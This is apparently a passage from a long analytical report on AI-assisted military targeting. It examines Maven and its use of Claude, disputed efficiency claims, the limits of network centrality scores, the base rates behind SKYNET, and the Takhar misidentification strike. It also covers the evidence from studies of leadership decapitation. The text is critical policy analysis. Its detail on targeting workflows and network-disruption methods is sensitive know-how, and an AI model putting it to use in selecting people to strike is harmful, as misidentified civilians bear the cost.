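The best-documented ranking in this sequence is in step five, where an algorithm ranks means of attack rather than targets. CSIS describes this algorithm but no equivalent for deciding which target matters most. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, similarly writes that Maven can suggest possible targets and help staff rank the ways of hitting one.

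Fixed targets often reach the system by another route. Former officials told Albergotti that Central Command keeps a list of targets the United States has compiled over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, they said, and reviewers look at a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They said AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. A bunker and a missile truck could therefore appear together on the board even though analysts nominated the bunker years ago and a program found the truck that morning. A reviewer would need to know how each target got there, because the bunker's file may be out of date and the truck's label may be wrong.

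### What the language model contributes

Palantir added Anthropic's language model Claude to its military software in late 2024. Accounts of Claude's part in targeting differ. In March 2026 the Washington Post, citing two people, reported that Maven, "powered by Claude", had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance (quoted by the blogger Reece, 2026). Klare writes that commanders can use the combined system to list targets by category, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

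Other sources give the language model a smaller role. According to *Kill Chain*, older programs for computer vision and combining sensor data handle detection, and the language model only summarises documents and handles queries. Albergotti also describes Claude as scanning and summarising documents. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) says that treating Claude as the main driver of American target acquisition appears mistaken, and considers Maven the more important system.

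According to CSIS, Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the Maven programme, said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. CSIS also lists three Palantir tools that use such models. One analyses documents that users upload, another provides assistants with access to an organisation's own information, and the third lets users build new functions without writing code.

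These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The Post credits the list to Maven with Claude inside it, not to Claude alone. A model that cannot recognise a tank in a photograph could still rank 300 sites by importance if an officer gave it descriptions of them. Klare does not explain how the system measures strategic importance or how far commanders follow its ranking. Even when a person assigns the score, a summary can affect the ranking, because the person may never see a detail it omits, such as the date of the last check.

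The model itself can be replaced. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that a Marine Corps colonel then said his service would not use Claude in Maven. According to *Kill Chain*, replacing a model is often a simple configuration change, but the Pentagon's research chief, quoted by CSIS, said that integrating one into classified systems takes a lot of work. Either way, staff would have reason to test whether the new model summarises the same file in the same way as the old one.

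### The case for speed and scale

Armed forces collect far more material than people can examine. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images. In Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock and nobody watched the recordings. Much of this material would never be examined if software did not screen it first.

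Software can also leave people more time to think. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time assembling data and 3 per cent analysing it. Staff moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the manual process as full of inefficiencies and chances for error. Putting the data, the map and the approvals in one place could remove some of those errors without handing any decision to a machine.

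Large staffs and slow procedures do not guarantee accuracy either. In *Beyond Targeting*, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) cite NATO's mistaken bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015. They argue that decision-support software could make planning faster and more flexible, with fewer people, while preserving quality and human judgement. Planning air missions normally takes 72 hours, and a commander who could shorten that would be less likely to strike on three-day-old information. Albergotti adds that software can process more information than human analysts do, so it might detect that an old entry in a target file is wrong.

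Supporters also insist that people have the final say. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and that advanced tools turn hours or days of processing into seconds.

In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, an anonymous official credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran as ten times what was possible before Maven. But the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven performed in that war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, munitions and the stock of prepared targets, so it does not measure the effect of the software alone.

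### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

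Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and observed one development exercise. The team does not define "performance", which could mean, for example, the number of targets, the time per target or the share correctly identified. Probasco explains that publishing details of a system in use would be inappropriate, so a proper measurement may exist, but outsiders cannot check it.

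The claim had become stronger by 2026, when Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had accomplished what "had required a team of 2,000". A cell that benefits from 2,000 staff is different from a team of 2,000, and a 2003 account suggests that the difference matters. Orban's *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*, an air force report written during the war, describes the cell as a "25-person team". The cell already had software that brought up maps, satellite photographs, and available aircraft and weapons in a few clicks, and it could arrange support for troops within two or three minutes.

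The larger number may refer to the staff of the headquarters around the cell. The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003) reports 1,966 people in the whole air operations centre on 21 March 2003, up from 672 before the war. That is close to the 2,000 that Probasco gives without a source. If this is the source, the comparison is between a small cell using Maven and the staff of an entire air campaign.

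Their workloads would then have been very different. *Air Force assesses impact of Iraq campaign* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that the campaign used 29,199 munitions. Only about 156 missions went against suspected leadership, terrorist or weapons-of-mass-destruction targets, and another 686 aircraft changed course to attack mobile targets. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) describes how the 2003 team also had to estimate the risk to civilians before each strike and choose weapons that would reduce it. The Scarlet Dragon exercises included filtering for lawful targets and ended with live fire, but at practice targets.

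It might therefore be fairer to compare 20 people with 25, or 20 plus their supporting staff with 2,000. These sources do not establish a hundredfold saving, but Maven may still save a great deal of labour, since one small team could search satellite images and pass targets to firing units in a single program.

Matching the 2003 cell's speed would not show that the targets were right, either. *Kill Chain* reports that Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders in 2003, none of which killed the intended person. The bombs were accurate but the intelligence was poor. Garlasco worked at the Pentagon, not in the cell on the Arabian Peninsula, so these strikes are evidence about the wider targeting system and do not measure the cell's accuracy.

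The essay also cites Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe's study of the cell. British officers led some shifts and reconsidered the risks more methodically before approving a strike. Fyfe reported no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage on those shifts. The British also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so the slower pace may not explain the result. Even so, comparing only staff numbers and speed would make their caution look like a disadvantage.

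Army leaders hoped to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. With 20 people, that allows 72 seconds per decision, or 36 seconds per person if two people look at every target. This might be enough time to reject an obvious false detection, but it would not be enough to read a target folder, and automation bias (relying on advice more than its accuracy warrants) would be a particular concern.

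### Judgements supported, narrowed or replaced

In the table below, software supports a judgement if people still make it, but with better information. It narrows the judgement if people choose among options the software selected, and replaces it if its result stands without anyone considering the individual case.

| Judgement | What the software does | What people do | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
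| Which images and documents deserve attention | Flags objects and picks out passages | Look at the selection, and at other material if they have time | Narrowed, or replaced for material nobody opens |
| What an object in an image is | Suggests a label | Confirm or reject it | Narrowed |
| Who has a tie to whom | Stores ties, and in some tools infers them from shared events | Record ties and set the rule for inferring them | Supported where people enter ties, replaced where the program infers them |
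| How important a target is | Stores a value in Ieva's scheme, or calculates a centrality score | Enter the value, or choose the measure | Supported in Ieva's scheme, replaced by a calculated score unless staff review it |
| What order the list takes | Sorts by the chosen score | Choose the score and may change the order | Replaced, unless someone changes the order |
| Whether to nominate a target | Proposes candidates | Move a candidate into the workflow | Narrowed for detected targets, supported for targets that analysts found |
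| Which weapon or unit to use | Ranks the options | Select one | Narrowed |
| Whether the target is lawful | Presents the file and tracks its progress | Lawyers and commanders assess it | Supported |
| Whether to attack | Presents the package for approval | Approve or reject it | Supported if there is time to examine it |
| What to strike next | Reviews damage reports and produces a new list, according to Klare | Review the new list | Narrowed |

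## When the network map or the identification is wrong

A centrality score is calculated from records, so its accuracy depends on how well they match real people and relationships. The match is often poor when the people are hiding. Malcolm Sparrow explained why in *The application of network analysis to criminal intelligence* (1991), a decade before the method became popular in American targeting. He thought police used network analysis far too little, but he warned that researchers had built most of its tools for small groups that did not change and had only one kind of tie.

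### Missing people, unclear edges and old ties

Intelligence records always have gaps, and the gaps are not random, because investigators look for ties where they already have suspicions. When Sparrow was writing, police analysts usually put the person with the most known associates at the centre of their charts. Sparrow objected that this may only be the person the police know most about.

Suppose a gang's leader has 20 contacts and its accountant has 10. If analysts record half of everyone's contacts, they will find about 10 and 5, and the leader still ranks first. But if they have tapped the accountant's phone, they might find 9 of his contacts and only 6 of the leader's, and the accountant ranks first. They may then watch the accountant even more closely and record more of his contacts, which will make the mistaken ranking look better supported.

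Covert networks also have no clear boundary. Some criminals matter because they have links to several organisations, so analysts have no obvious rule for whom to leave off the chart. Their choice affects the scores. Closeness depends on the distance to everyone included, so adding a courier's 20 relatives makes the courier look more central. Sparrow, who used a slightly different formula for closeness, considered the measure arbitrary for this reason. He preferred betweenness for finding weak points, but betweenness is the score that fell sharply in the nine-person network when one tie was missing.

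Relationships change as well. Every call or meeting has a date, but a table that records only whether two people are linked leaves it out, so a friendship that ended three years ago counts as much as a call yesterday. Analysts can discard old records, but a three-month cut-off might remove a courier who makes contact twice a year. Records about buildings also go out of date, as they apparently had before the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

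### How much missing data a ranking can stand

In *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006) tested how errors in network data affect centrality scores. They generated random networks of different sizes and densities, then deleted ties and nodes or added false ones. The scores' accuracy declined "smoothly and predictably" as errors increased. They concluded that researchers should be able to calculate confidence intervals, which are ranges of plausible values around a result, for random networks with random errors.

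That result is reassuring for researchers who survey a workplace, because they have a staff list and can calculate their response rate. They often want 80 per cent, according to Connectedness (2005), a blog that discussed the study before its publication. Analysts studying an insurgency have no such list, so they cannot tell whether they have recorded 80 per cent of the ties or 30. Their errors are also systematic, so the result for random errors may not apply. Even where accuracy declines smoothly on average, one person's rank can still jump.

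*Measurement error in network data* adds two kinds of error to the four: merging two nodes into one, and splitting one node into several. Its simulations used an online social network and a network of publications that cite one another. Most errors tended to distort degree, eigenvector centrality and two other measures more where a few nodes had very many ties and where a node's neighbours often had ties to each other. An insurgency of close-knit cells around a few well-connected people might fit that description, although the simulations did not include one.

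### From a phone to a person to a fighter

Merging and splitting are particular risks when the nodes are phones. An agency records a phone number or the identity of a SIM card or handset, and someone then has to infer who was using it. People lend phones to relatives, sell them and carry more than one. A man who uses three SIM cards may appear on the chart as three minor figures, and if he gives one away, the new owner may appear to have his contacts. *Criminal network analysis* (2005) describes a similar problem in police files, where false names and repeated entries can make one criminal look like several.

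Sparrow suggested finding such duplicates by looking for pairs of names with many contacts in common but no direct tie. Two names for the same person should have no direct tie because people have little reason to phone themselves, and the pattern is very unusual between different people. The test would work less well if two agencies had watched different parts of the person's life, because the two names would then share few recorded contacts.

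Even a correct identification does not show that someone belongs to an armed group. A fighter may phone his mother, his landlord and a garage, and a local official may have to talk to both sides. The West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Social Network Analysis Primer* (2021), a briefing for a British police authority, advises that if a suspect, A, has a tie to B, and B has a tie to C, investigators should require additional evidence before concluding that A and C are associated.

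In *Social network analysis and counterterrorism*, Moncrieff, Kilibarda and Gaggioli argue that network analysis is "fundamentally incompatible" with the targeting rules of international humanitarian law because the data do not concern the legal criteria. The scores in the nine-person network, for example, could not show whether X was a courier or a landlord. Moncrieff and his co-authors do see other uses for the method, such as judging how strongly two armed factions are connected or studying a group's internal structure. Their objection is strongest against attacking someone because of a score, and weaker if the score only prompts analysts to find out what the person does.

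### Stellar Wind's dead ends

In October 2001 President Bush authorised a secret programme, later known as Stellar Wind, under which the National Security Agency (NSA) collected phone and e-mail metadata, which are records of who contacted whom and when. The programme also intercepted the content of some calls and e-mails. The NSA passed suspicious phone numbers and e-mail addresses to the FBI as tips.

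The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes how the FBI handled the NSA's tips. The NSA rated each tip to help the FBI set priorities, but in early 2003 the FBI generally stopped including the ratings in its instructions to field offices. A team at headquarters made its own assessment, usually ordering agents to act on phone numbers that were new to the FBI and leaving them discretion over numbers already in the files. About half of the leads sent to Detroit and Seattle required action. Agents typically searched government and commercial databases for the number and asked local authorities to do the same. Some complained of too little guidance on what to do with the tips.

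Few of the tips were useful. The FBI's lawyers examined a sample and counted a tip as a "significant contribution" if it helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or develop an informant. Only 1.2 per cent did, according to the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Report shows doubts about value of NSA* (2015). A later review of leads from one part of the programme, covering August 2004 to January 2006, found none that were useful. The newspaper dates the sample to 2004, but the inspector general dates the FBI's surveys to 2006.

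CorpWatch's *Drone, Inc*, a critical report on drone warfare, reports that FBI agents spoke of "Pizza Hut cases" because phone numbers that looked central to a terrorist network often belonged to takeaway restaurants. The software could have calculated the centrality scores correctly, because a restaurant that many unrelated people phone has a high degree and lies on the shortest route between many of its customers.

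The tips outside the 1.2 per cent may still have been factually accurate, since the calls had presumably taken place. A tip that helps to clear someone may also have value, and Gant News reports that FBI officials still considered the programme useful. The government blacked out the descriptions of the programme's successes before releasing the report, so outsiders cannot judge them. The failures mostly wasted agents' time and brought official attention to people who had done nothing wrong. If a targeting staff treated tips of this quality as identifications, nearly all its attacks could hit the wrong people.

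### SKYNET and the journalist

The NSA's *SKYNET* slides, dated June 2012, describe a different approach, which looked for similar behaviour without following chains of calls. Analysts had phone and SIM numbers for seven known couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. They wanted to search about 55 million phone identifiers seen in Pakistan for other people who used phones in a similar way. The program compared 80 features of each identifier's travel and use. For instance, couriers travelled more often than the typical user.

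A companion presentation in The Intercept's *SKYNET* documents lists other behaviour that the wider system searched for, including rarely using a phone, taking only incoming calls, often switching the phone off and repeatedly changing SIM cards or handsets. Innocent people might do the same to save money or battery power.

The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a fuller copy of the courier slides, includes the highest-scoring identifier among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore. The NSA thought it probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, who had been Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief. The same slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, and noted that he worked for Al Jazeera.

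Zaidan had met Osama bin Laden as a reporter and received al-Qaeda's videotapes for broadcast, so his work could take him to the same places as a courier. The program may have correctly matched his phone's activity to a courier's, but it could not identify the reason for the match. According to CorpWatch, Zaidan replied that his televised reports already showed where he had been and whom he had met, and that a journalist naturally has important people's phone numbers. He also pointed out that al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood are enemies. CorpWatch considers it unclear whether the NSA believed he was guilty or only used him as an example. He left Pakistan after the slides became public.

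### A small error rate over 55 million phones

The NSA tested the program by hiding one of the seven couriers at a time. It trained the program on the other six, then checked whether the program could pick out the hidden one from among 100,000 randomly chosen identifiers, which the NSA assumed were innocent. The most successful method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. At a setting that missed half the couriers, it wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of these identifiers. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

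These rates sound excellent, but they are shares of the innocent identifiers. A person reviewing the flags needs to know what share of them belong to couriers, and this depends on the base rate, which is how common couriers are in the population:

share of flags that are right = (h × K) ÷ (h × K + f × (N − K))

N is the number of identifiers scanned, K is the number that belong to couriers, h is the share of couriers the program catches and f is the false-alarm rate. If N is 55 million, the program would wrongly flag about 99,000 identifiers at the higher false-alarm rate and about 4,400 at the lower one. The slides do not give K, so the table shows results for several values, all with h set to one half.

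| Couriers' identifiers among the 55 million | Couriers flagged | Share of flags that are right, at 0.18% false alarms | Share of flags that are right, at 0.008% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.005% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4.8% | 53% |

Even at the lower rate, about 8,800 of the identifiers would have to belong to couriers for half the flags to be correct. That seems an implausibly large number of people to be carrying messages for al-Qaeda's leaders.

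The evidence for both false-alarm rates is also weak. In a sample of 100,000, a rate of 0.008 per cent is eight identifiers, and half of seven couriers is three or four. In SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, Jim Treinen of the security company ProtectWise said that training on so few examples risked overly optimistic results. The statistician Patrick Ball, quoted by CorpWatch, warned that the test would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for training and testing. The slides show that it held back each courier in turn from training, which partly answers this objection, but it is less clear whether it also held back the innocent identifiers. If it did not, the true false-alarm rate would probably be higher. Analysts had also kept only numbers with "interesting" travel patterns when adding training examples, so the program may partly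 have learned what they already found interesting.

The score was still informative. In the final version, the 100 highest-scoring identifiers included six that the NSA already had under surveillance, 46 times as many as chance would predict. The top 500 included 21. The NSA reasonably took this as a sign that it was on the right track, but the result does not show how many of the 100 were couriers. Some of the six may have been under surveillance by mistake, and the other 94 could have been undiscovered couriers, more journalists, or people who drove for a living.

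The table also does not show how many people the United States attacked. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* also put the number of false alarms at about 99,000, but cautioned that the slides were old and that the NSA might since have improved or abandoned the method. SC Magazine answered the question in its headline with "probably not".

### Two men in Takhar

A strike in Afghanistan is better evidence of what can happen when forces act directly on an identification. On 2 September 2010, US forces attacked a convoy in the northern province of Takhar. ISAF, the NATO-led force, announced the death of Muhammad Amin, whom it described as the Taliban's deputy shadow governor. Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, concluded that the strike had instead killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. Amanullah was campaigning for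 his nephew, a parliamentary candidate.

Kate Clark, an analyst at the Afghanistan Analysts Network, interviewed survivors, Afghan officials and senior officers of the special forces unit responsible. The officers' account, as quoted in emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011), suggests the following sequence:

1. A detainee in US custody gave information that led the unit to Amin, who was his relative.
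2. Analysts monitored mobile phones and mapped a group of people with links to the Taliban and an allied Uzbek movement.
3. Amin had been calling a number in Kabul. Analysts came to believe that someone had then passed that number's SIM card to him.
4. The person using the SIM card called himself Zabet Amanullah, which the analysts took to be Amin's alias.
5. The unit followed the phone and attacked.

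If Clark is right, the third step merged two men into one node with Amin's rank in the insurgency and Amanullah's contacts. CorpWatch writes that Amanullah's calls connected him to some of the most important people in the province, as expected of a prominent political figure. Analysts who believed he was a Taliban leader could read the same calls as confirmation.

Amanullah was well known in Takhar and at the presidential palace, and he had appeared in local media during the campaign. According to Clark, the most basic background check would have revealed this. Amin told another researcher that he had spoken to Amanullah by phone two days before the strike. Under Sparrow's test for duplicates, a call between two names is a reason to doubt that they belong to one person. The evidence for the call is Amin's own account, but a unit monitoring the phone could presumably have checked it.

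The military disputed the finding. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) reports that a joint team with Afghan ministries was "very confident" the strike had killed Amin, although it could not rule out civilian casualties. The team noted that passengers had carried weapons and that video showed no campaign material on the outside of the vehicle. The special forces officers later told Clark that their technical evidence was irrefutable. When Clark asked about the real Amanullah, they argued that they had been targeting the telephones, not tracking a name. This defence is weak because evidence of a phone's location, however good, does not show who is holding it.

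Clark has the stronger case. She reports in *Afghanistan* that Michael Semple, a Harvard academic, found Amin alive in Peshawar after his supposed death and interviewed him. ISAF called its intelligence "extremely accurate" but did not explain publicly how it had connected the phone to Amin. In November 2013 a London judge dismissed a claim by Amanullah's son-in-law, but the ruling did not settle who had died. Clark (2014) explains in *The Takhar Case* that it concerned the alleged role of a British police agency in compiling the target list.

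The strike also killed nine other people. Clark found that the military had wrongly assumed they were Taliban because they were travelling with Amanullah, whom it had misidentified.

### When a score only starts an inquiry

Supporters of such tools can reply that a score is meant to help analysts decide where to look first, not to prove anything. The ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015) page describes a final stage called "analytic triage", which suggests that the NSA expected people to examine the results. A list can also be nearly all wrong and still save a great deal of work. If there are 100 couriers, the search with the lower false-alarm rate flags 4,450 identifiers, 50 of them correctly. That is one courier in 89 flags, compared with one in 550,000 identifiers before the search.

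The reply holds if the inquiry brings in new evidence. Suppose analysts check the 4,450 flags with a method that confirms 90 per cent of real couriers and wrongly confirms 5 per cent of everyone else. That leaves 45 couriers and 220 other people, so 17 per cent of the names are right. A second check of the same quality leaves about 40 couriers and 11 others, which raises the share to 79 per cent, though about one name in five is still wrong.

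Multiple checks work only if they are independent, meaning that an innocent person flagged by one is no more likely to be flagged by the next. A second program that also looked at travel would probably flag Zaidan again, for the same reason as the first. Reading his published work or asking colleagues what he did would be a different kind of check. In Takhar, the unit had a lot of phone data, but Clark found almost no human intelligence to compare with it.

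Checking also takes time. If each flag needed two working days, 4,400 false alarms would occupy 40 analysts for a year, and 99,000 would occupy 900. A force with fewer analysts has to raise the threshold for flagging someone and miss more couriers, leave most flags unexamined, or check each flag faster and probably less well.

The harm a poorly checked name can cause also depends on how the name is used. A neglected Stellar Wind tip might stay in a file. But once someone was on the Joint Prioritised Effects List, the military's list of people to capture or kill in Afghanistan, forces could detain or kill him whether he was fighting or asleep, Clark writes. A mistaken entry therefore remained dangerous until somebody noticed it.

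## Whether striking the top-ranked targets achieves the aim

Suppose the map is accurate and every name on it belongs to the right person. A commander who strikes the people at the top of the ranking is still relying on an argument with several premises:

1. The attack removes the person.
2. The loss breaks up the network or makes its members harder to reach.
3. The group needed what the person did in that position.
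4. Nobody can take over the work, and members cannot find another route to one another, before the loss has hurt the group.
5. A weakened group does less of what the commander wants to stop, and this gain outweighs any retaliation, harm to bystanders and lost intelligence.

Centrality scores help judge only whether removing a person would break up the network, and the removal itself is uncertain. Johnston's *Does Decapitation Work?* examines 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leaders of insurgencies between 1975 and 2003, of which only 46 (39 per cent) succeeded. Raids and sweeps removed the leader in 64 per cent of cases and bombs in 29 per cent. Forces today may do better, but a lower-ranked person whom troops can reach may still be a more promising target than a higher-ranked one whom they can only bomb.

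### Fragmentation and military effect

Network researchers usually define disruption by structure. *Network disruption via continuous batch removal*, a study of the Sicilian Mafia, looks for the smallest set of nodes whose removal most shrinks the largest connected component, the biggest group of nodes that can all still reach one another. This is close to the fragmentation measure F in the key-player problem. But an insurgency could split into two halves that both keep planting bombs, or lose its only bomb-maker and stay fully connected. A bomb-maker who deals with only two people would have a low degree and might have zero betweenness.

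A Brazilian police operation shows that disrupting a network can differ from achieving an operation's aim. Between 2014 and 2016 the Federal Police raided a ring that shared child abuse images on the dark web. Da Cunha, MacCarron and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing police topological efficiency in a major sting operation*, found that only 7.4 per cent of the forum's users shared relevant content. Police would have had to target about 60 per cent of this core to break its connectivity completely, and the arrests affected the structure about as much as removing users at random would have. Measured by disruption to the network, the operation achieved little, but it took offenders off the forum, which was presumably a large part of its purpose.

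The best choice of target can also depend on how many people a force can reach. *The responsiveness of criminal networks to intentional attacks* (Duxbury and Haynie, 2020) used a simulation built from 16,847 drug deals among 7,295 users of an online market. It compared deleting structurally important users, deleting many weakly connected ones, and flooding the market with noisy signals. Deleting the important users worked on a large scale, but when the attack reached only a small part of the network, the other two methods deterred more buyers and transactions. Striking a short list of central people also reaches only a small part of a network, though the result may not carry over to insurgents because they cannot leave as easily as customers.

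Freeman (2014) argues in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting* that removing leaders is most likely to be effective when they perform important functions for the organisation. Price, in *Targeting Top Terrorists*, adds that they must also be hard to replace. Johnston's example of a leader who met both conditions is Rohana Wijeweera, who planned the strategy and operations of a communist insurgency in Sri Lanka. After the authorities captured him, his subordinates could not carry out his plans, and the government quickly defeated the group.

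### What happened when groups lost their leaders

The main studies look at leaders, whom researchers identify by rank or power. None tests whether striking people with high centrality scores achieves the aim, so they offer only indirect evidence about strikes based on a ranking of nodes.

After the attacks of 2001, senior US officials saw manhunts for al-Qaeda's leaders as "the silver bullet against terrorism", according to Texas National Security Review's *No Silver Bullets*. Jenna Jordan, then a doctoral student in Chicago, challenged that view in 2009 after examining 298 cases from 1945 to 2004 in which groups lost leaders. She counted a case as a success if the group was then inactive for two years, and only 17 per cent met that test, University of Chicago Magazine's *Rethinking the rolling heads* reports. Groups that had lost leaders were less likely to collapse than groups that had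 not, especially if they were large, old or religious.

Price and Johnston reached more favourable conclusions in 2012, in the same issue of the journal *International Security*.

| Study | Cases | Measure of success | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan's 2009 study | 298 removals of top leaders and people just below them | Group inactive for two years | Groups that kept their leaders | 17% success, and groups that kept their leaders collapsed more often |
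| Price | 207 terrorist groups, 1970–2008, with 204 removals of top leaders | Group ends, however long that takes | Groups that had not lost a leader | Groups that lost a leader were 3.6 to 6.7 times more likely to end |
| Johnston | 118 attempts on top leaders in 90 campaigns, 1975–2003 | Campaign ends, government wins, or violence falls | Failed attempts | Chance of the campaign ending that year rose by 27 percentage points, and of government victory by 32 |

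Johnston's comparison assumes that chance decides whether an attempt on a leader succeeds. In 1916, for example, US agents poisoned the coffee of the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa, who drank at least half of it and became only mildly ill. If the assumption holds, the failed attempts show roughly what would have happened in the successful cases had the leader survived. Johnston found that successes and failures came from settings similar in wealth, terrain, type of government and army size, though the countries where attempts succeeded had somewhat larger populations.

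The estimated effects are large, given that a campaign in Johnston's data had only about a 9 per cent chance of ending in any given year. The results for violence are less certain. His simplest models showed no clear effect on deaths or the number of attacks. When he controlled for region and type of attempt, his estimates implied that attacks fell by about half, and by about four-fifths when he also controlled for the previous year's attacks.

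A possible weakness of Johnston's method is that none of the characteristics he compared measures the quality of intelligence. A government with good informers may be more likely both to hit the leader and to win the war. Price faced a similar problem, so he looked at leaders who had died of illness or in accidents. Their groups were 2.5 times more likely to end than others, which suggests that losing a leader in itself matters. However, there were few such deaths, and the result fell just short of statistical significance.

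Price also found that the effect fades with time, according to the formula

multiplier = e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

where t is in years. Price reads it as a matter of the group's age. A group that loses its leader in its first year is more than eight times as likely to end as one that does not, and the effect halves after about ten years. He writes that it may disappear at about twenty. The formula still gives a multiplier of 2 at that point and reaches 1 only at about thirty, so he is presumably allowing for statistical uncertainty.

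### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers count. If a group loses three leaders, years apart, and then collapses, Jordan's method records one success and two failures, while Price records one group that ended. In Price's data, 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years, or about 30 per cent. Dividing the same 40 endings by his 204 leader removals gives about 20 per cent, close to Jordan's 17.

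The larger difference between Jordan's and Price's studies is in how they compare groups. A success rate of 17 per cent could be good or bad, depending on how many groups would have ended anyway. Jordan's comparison with groups that kept their leaders may mislead, because a group has to survive long enough to lose a leader, so long-lived groups tend to be over-represented among those that did. Price's models reduce this problem by comparing groups' risk of ending at each age.

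Price also objects that a two-year limit treats anything short of rapid collapse as failure. Jordan (2012), in *Article Review 15*, replies that if a group ends ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the group's end. Both are right, and no cut-off avoids both problems, because a longer period captures more delayed effects but also more unrelated causes.

Price and Jordan also disagree about size. Price's models found that it made no significant difference, but his raw figures are less clear:

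| Members | Groups that lost a leader and ended | Other groups that ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 36 of 37 (97%) | 8 of 11 (73%) |
| 100–999 | 39 of 63 (62%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| 1,000–10,000 | 14 of 25 (56%) | 13 of 27 (48%) |
| More than 10,000 | 4 of 6 (67%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| All | 93 of 131 (71%) | 44 of 76 (58%) |

These percentages ignore how long each group lasted, and Price's text gives slightly different totals. Still, the gap is largest among the smallest groups, as Jordan would expect, and there is no sign of a benefit among the largest groups. However, only six groups of more than 10,000 members lost a leader, which is too few to rule out a benefit.

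The results also depend on which cases each study includes. Johnston studied guerrilla campaigns whether or not the insurgents attacked civilians, so, as Jordan notes, his sample differs from the terrorism datasets. Johnston's data also stop in 2003, before many of the strikes that Jordan considers unsuccessful. He found that removing a leader may help more in older campaigns, which contradicts both Jordan and Price. But he only compared campaigns older than about ten years with younger ones, so he could have missed a decline in the benefit after twenty years.

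Peace Science Digest summarises a later civil-war study which found that removing a leader makes a war more likely to end but has no apparent effect on whether the government wins. Unless the government also won militarily, there was a good chance that the rebels would regroup and fight again. A pause before renewed fighting could therefore count as a success by Johnston's measure of termination.

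Johnston and Price studied only top leaders, which may be the most important limit on applying their results to ranking software. Jordan's 2019 book covers 1,276 cases from 1970 to 2016, and NDU Press (2023) reports that removing the top leader reduced terrorist activity more than removing people at the next level down. Most people on a list of several hundred names are lower-ranking, so the 2012 estimates are probably too high for most of them.

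### How networks recover

*Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark* (Jordan, 2014) attributes the variation in results to organisations' resilience, which depends on bureaucracy and on support from the surrounding community. Older and larger groups tend to have clear procedures for choosing a successor. Jordan predicted that the deaths of Osama bin Laden and other senior figures were unlikely to cause al-Qaeda to decline significantly. A table of who phoned whom would not show a group's succession procedures or its community support.

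A network can recover quickly even if nobody replaces the person removed. In the nine-person network, if D phones E after X's removal, that one new tie reconnects everyone who is left. It also shortens the average distance between members of the two groups from 3.5 steps, when X carried the messages, to 2.5. The network is then more efficient but also more dependent on D and E, because all traffic between the groups passes through them.

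In *The Relative Ineffectiveness of Criminal Network Disruption* (2014), Duijn, Kashirin and Sloot simulated attacks on a criminal network recorded by the Dutch police and found that it could recover and become more efficient. This efficiency also left its members more exposed, which made the network less secure. Police who kept watching the network might therefore benefit even from a first round of arrests that failed to break it.

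*Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparative research in which Mafia-type networks, held together by personal contact, broke more easily than decentralised or ideological ones but often recovered faster. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability*, a study of Brazilian police intelligence, uses τ (tau) for the time a network needs to settle after an attack. Police who strike again before τ has passed can treat their map of the network as fixed, but after that they need a new one. The researchers had only one snapshot of the network, so they could not estimate τ, and a military staff with one snapshot would have the same difficulty.

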